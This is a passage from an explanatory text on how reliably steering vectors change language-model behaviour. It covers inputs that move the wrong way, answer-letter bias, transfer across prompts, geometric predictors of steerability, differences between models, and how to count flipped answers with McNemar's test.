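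If about 50 percent of inputs are anti-steerable, the vector may have little effect, or it may strongly help half the inputs and strongly harm the rest. Even a vector with no systematic effect would move about half the inputs each way, so only the sizes of the slopes can distinguish these cases. A fall in m also doesn't necessarily change the answer. If m drops from 3 to 2.5, the model still prefers y⁺.

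When a judge scores free text, noise in the scores can also produce negative slopes. If every input had a true slope of 0.2 and the error in measuring it had a standard deviation of 0.2, about 16 percent of inputs would look anti-steerable.

### Forty behaviours in two models

Tan and colleagues tested difference-in-means steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They used 40 datasets covering personality, political and ethical views, and behaviours related to AI risk. A language model wrote most of the questions.

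Slopes varied widely within every dataset. Every dataset had some anti-steerable inputs, and in several, almost half were. The slopes for one kind of corrigibility, accepting a neutral change of goals, clustered around a high value, while those for preferring immediate rewards formed two clusters. In some datasets with two clusters, one lay below zero, so the vector had a real effect on those inputs but in the wrong direction. A poor choice of layer is an unlikely explanation, since a new search on the worst datasets found almost the same best layers.

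Braun and colleagues repeated the measurement on 36 of these datasets with the same Llama model. About a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, Braun (2025) reports that even in the six datasets that steered best, between 9.5 and 22.5 percent of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the format of the training prompts. These results confirm the original finding on the same model and questions, but they don't show that it holds for others. Luo and colleagues included the worst-affected questions in their comparison with control directions because some inputs move the wrong way.

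### When the answer letter matters more than the behaviour

Tan and colleagues suspected that some vectors represented features of the question format. They had balanced the training examples so that the target answer was "A" as often as "B" and, where applicable, "Yes" as often as "No". The vectors still worked better for some arrangements of the answers than for others. The corrigibility vector was more effective when the corrigible answer was "B", while a vector for self-awareness was more effective when the target answer was "A". Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than towards "No". These factors explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of it was unexplained.

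Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. It differs from a model's ordinary preference for one letter, which an experimenter can correct by adjusting the scores. That adjustment adds the same amount with and without steering, so it doesn't change how far steering moves the score.

The ten invented questions show how much a letter can distort the result. Suppose the honest answer was "B" in the six that moved by +1.0 and "A" in the four that moved by −0.5. If c is the effect of honesty and b is the effect of favouring "B", then

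c + b = 1.0 and c − b = −0.5

which gives c = 0.25 and b = 0.75. The vector promotes the letter "B" three times as strongly as it promotes honesty. The mean of +0.4 also overstates the honesty effect, because "B" was the honest answer more often than "A". A balanced test would bring the mean down to 0.25, but questions with "A" as the honest answer would still move the wrong way. Asking every question in both arrangements lets an experimenter estimate c and b separately.

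### Changed prompts

A steering vector also has to work with prompts unlike those used to build it. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They built some vectors with a neutral prompt and others with a system message that conflicted with the user's instruction in the test.

Datasets that steered well under the original prompt tended to steer well under the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Rank correlation reflects only the order of the datasets, so it would be perfect even if every slope had halved. Average steerability fell under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. Yang and colleagues tested several languages and also found that a strength chosen on English prompts could do more damage in other languages.

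Steering transferred somewhat better from one prompt to another when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and how well steering transferred was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. These correlations are fairly weak, but the pattern is inconvenient for developers, who usually want steering to produce behaviour the model doesn't already show.

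Sometimes the model has little room to change. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that steering towards corrigibility had a smaller effect than steering away from it, because the models were already highly corrigible. Such limits are more visible when the effect is measured in probabilities. Raising m by 1 increases the probability of the target answer from 50 to 73 percent if m starts at 0, but only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent if it starts at 4. A small change in probability may therefore be due more to the unsteered model's starting probability than to the vector.

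### Predicting which behaviours will steer reliably

The same vector can have opposite effects on two inputs because the later layers respond differently to it. A small step αv changes the score of input i by about α(v·gᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient of that input's score. Since v is fixed, all the variation comes from gᵢ. An input is anti-steerable if the angle between v and gᵢ exceeds 90 degrees. A reliable vector has to keep this angle below 90 degrees for nearly all inputs, and a good average effect doesn't guarantee that.

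Braun and colleagues looked for warning signs in the examples used to build the vector. One was directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference dᵢ and the steering vector. Because v is the average of these differences, the average of dᵢ·v is ‖v‖². If every difference has length L, dividing by L‖v‖ gives

average cosine = ‖v‖ / L

The steering vector is therefore shorter when the individual differences point in conflicting directions, because they partly cancel. In Braun's thesis, the differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, which by this formula gives an average cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable datasets, they were more than four times as long, which gives an average cosine below 0.25.

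High agreement also makes label-shuffled controls harder to beat, because they keep more of the target direction.

Braun and colleagues also measured how well the steering direction separates activations for the two answers. They projected the activations onto the line between the two class means and computed

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the means of the projected activations and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, a d′ of 4 leaves about 2 percent of each class on the wrong side of the midpoint. A d′ of 1 leaves 31 percent.

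Both measures predicted larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs across the 36 datasets, and the thesis reports that the rank correlations were statistically significant. The measures also correlate with each other, so poor values on both are not independent evidence that a dataset will be hard to steer. Each measure gives one value per dataset, which helps identify behaviours that will be hard to steer but not the particular questions on which a vector will fail.

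Braun also tried directions chosen to separate the classes. One method, linear discriminant analysis, separated them completely even in a dataset where steering worked badly. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly, because Braun fitted the direction to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each and measured separation on the same activations. This problem also inflated the result of Aamir and Bin Adil's pilot.

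More training examples would probably not have made these vectors much more reliable. For most datasets, a vector built from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one built from 500. Braun concludes that many behaviours don't correspond to one direction that works for every input, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and that a coherent representation of the behaviour may produce both good geometry and reliable steering.

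Later studies extend the idea to more models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* reports that simple measures of separation correlate consistently with steerability across model families, after controlling for major confounders. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how closely a concept's representation aligns with the model's output, and finds that this alignment has rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 with the effect of steering. Values computed in Gemma also predicted steering effects in Qwen and Llama models, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. According to that paper, a concept can be present in the activations but not respond to steering if its representation isn't aligned with the output.

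Other researchers try to account for differences between inputs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to predict from a model's internal states whether a steering attempt will succeed before the model finishes its answer. *IDEEA* (2026) chooses the steering direction for each input by matching that input's activations to clusters. Accurate predictions for each input would make conditional steering more useful, because the system could leave the model unsteered when the vector was likely to backfire.

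### Variation between models and methods

Results from one or two models may not apply to others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the methods was the usual difference-in-means vector for a behaviour, so the study is evidence about steering in general rather than about that method.

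Two of the methods are meant to make a model perform a task without examples in its prompt. Function vectors, which Shih and colleagues also used, add the average outputs of selected attention heads. Task vectors replace the activation at one layer with an activation from a prompt that contains examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried both on eleven tasks, such as finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. They compared accuracy with that of the same model with five examples in its prompt.

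| Share of model–task combinations above this fraction of five-example accuracy | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the best settings, function vectors failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of combinations. These figures are generous because the researchers searched over layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads and kept the highest score for each combination. Some of those high scores are probably partly due to luck, since function vectors were tested on only 50 word pairs per task.

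The remaining method, DoLa, compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown. It doesn't edit activations. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, it raised the original Llama 7B from 26 to 32 percent correct, left Llama 2 7B at 29 percent, and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44 to 39 percent.

Da Silva and colleagues checked whether the number of layers, the type of attention, the vocabulary size or other design features explained the differences between models, but found no clear pattern. The models also differed in training data and methods, which the researchers couldn't vary separately. A developer therefore has little reason to assume that a method validated on one model will work on another of similar size.

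### Answers that change behind a steady score

Averages can hide off-target effects in the same way. Suppose a model answers 65 of 100 general-knowledge questions correctly both with and without an honesty vector:

| Number of questions | Right when steered | Wrong when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Right when unsteered | 57 | 8 |
| Wrong when unsteered | 8 | 27 |

Steering made eight correct answers wrong and eight wrong answers correct, so accuracy is unchanged. A flip count includes all 16 changes, which matters because the eight corrections don't help someone who relied on the answers that became wrong.

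Accuracy alone often leaves the number of flipped answers very uncertain. In Luo and colleagues' test with users who were wrong, Qwen went from 51 correct answers to 50 out of 64. Between 1 and 27 answers could have flipped, since the same drop would occur if one right answer became wrong, or if 14 right answers became wrong and all 13 wrong ones became right.

McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. If b answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the statistic is

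χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

McNemar's test uses only the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) used it to compare language-model agents question by question. If steering breaks 12 answers and repairs 4, χ² is 4 and the p-value is about 0.046, but the chi-squared approximation is rough for so few flips. The exact version, which *ARGORA* (2026) used for another comparison of paired answers, treats each flip as a fair coin toss and gives a two-sided p-value of 0.077 for the same counts. A two-sided test is usually right for off-target effects because steering could make the answers better or worse.

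The test is about net change, so it can't detect a balanced disturbance. Eight flips each way give a χ² of zero, as do 30 each way. The total number of flips has to be reported separately and compared with a baseline. If the model always picks its most likely answer, repeating the unsteered run should produce almost no flips. If it samples its answers, the baseline can be high. A model with a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly would, on average, flip 18 of 100 answers between two unsteered runs, since

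2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The 16 flips in the example would then not be evidence of an off-target effect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found this problem in a closed model. Reordering the answer options changed the model's answers about as often as repeating the question with the options in the same order.

Counts of off-target flips in both directions seem to be rare in steering research. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) counts flips between "yes" and "no" and compares them with the effect of random perpendicular directions, but there the flips are the intended result. Studies with paired confidence intervals contain most of the necessary information already. With n questions and a standard error of SE for the change in accuracy, written as a fraction, the total number of flips is approximately

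b + c ≈ n² SE² + (b − c)² / n

In the earlier example with 1,500 questions, this recovers the 90 flips, apart from rounding, from the standard error of 0.63 percentage points. The count still leaves out changes from one wrong option to another, which don't affect accuracy but may be a sign that steering has made the model favour a particular letter.

### Whether the dataset, the vector or the model is responsible

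Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The rank correlation between their Llama and Qwen results was 0.77 under the original prompts, and correlations in further comparisons with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B were also high. This is compatible with da Silva and colleagues' results, despite the apparent contradiction, because rank correlation doesn't measure how strongly each model responds. If three behaviours have slopes of 3, 2 and 1 in one model and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in another, the rank correlation is perfect even though the first model responds ten times as strongly. Differences in methods and tasks may also explain some of the contrast.

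The dataset provides both the examples used to build the vector and the questions used to test it, so low slopes could come either from poor examples or from a behaviour with no single direction. Braun and colleagues tried to improve the examples by building vectors from seven prompt formats, with different combinations of instructions, worked examples and an answer letter. Some of the vectors pointed in very different directions, with cosines as low as 0.07, but their average effects were similar and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun concludes in a thesis that the low slopes are mainly due to how the behaviour is represented, and that better training data can't fix the problem.

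In the thesis, however, the effects of the different vectors were much less consistent across individual questions, and some were negatively correlated. The share of failures therefore seems to depend mostly on the behaviour, while which questions fail seems to depend partly on the vector. Averaging several vectors might therefore reduce failures. If seven vectors each failed on a third of inputs, and their effects were independent, normally distributed and additive, their average would fail on about 13 percent. Real vectors for the same behaviour are unlikely to be fully independent, so the gain would probably be smaller.

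To find the source of the failures, an experimenter can vary the vector, the model and the questions separately. Suppose an honesty vector fails on 40 percent of questions:

- If the failures follow the answer letter, the vector partly represents that letter and can't yet support a claim about honesty.
- If several well-built vectors fail on the same questions in one model but work in others, any claim about honesty has to be limited to the models where they work.
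- If the same questions fail in every model, they may measure something different from the rest. Admitting ignorance and contradicting a user, for example, may need separate vectors.

Moving the score in the right direction on most questions doesn't identify a vector's concept either, because the vector may have come from data about something else. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* lists the most accurate vector for each of five datasets, where accuracy is how often the vector moved the score in the right direction. In four cases, the best vector came from a different dataset. For general self-awareness, it was a corrigibility vector, with an accuracy of 72.6 percent, even though the cosine between the two datasets' vectors was −0.42. Picking the best of several vectors favours lucky results, so the ranking may not hold on new questions.
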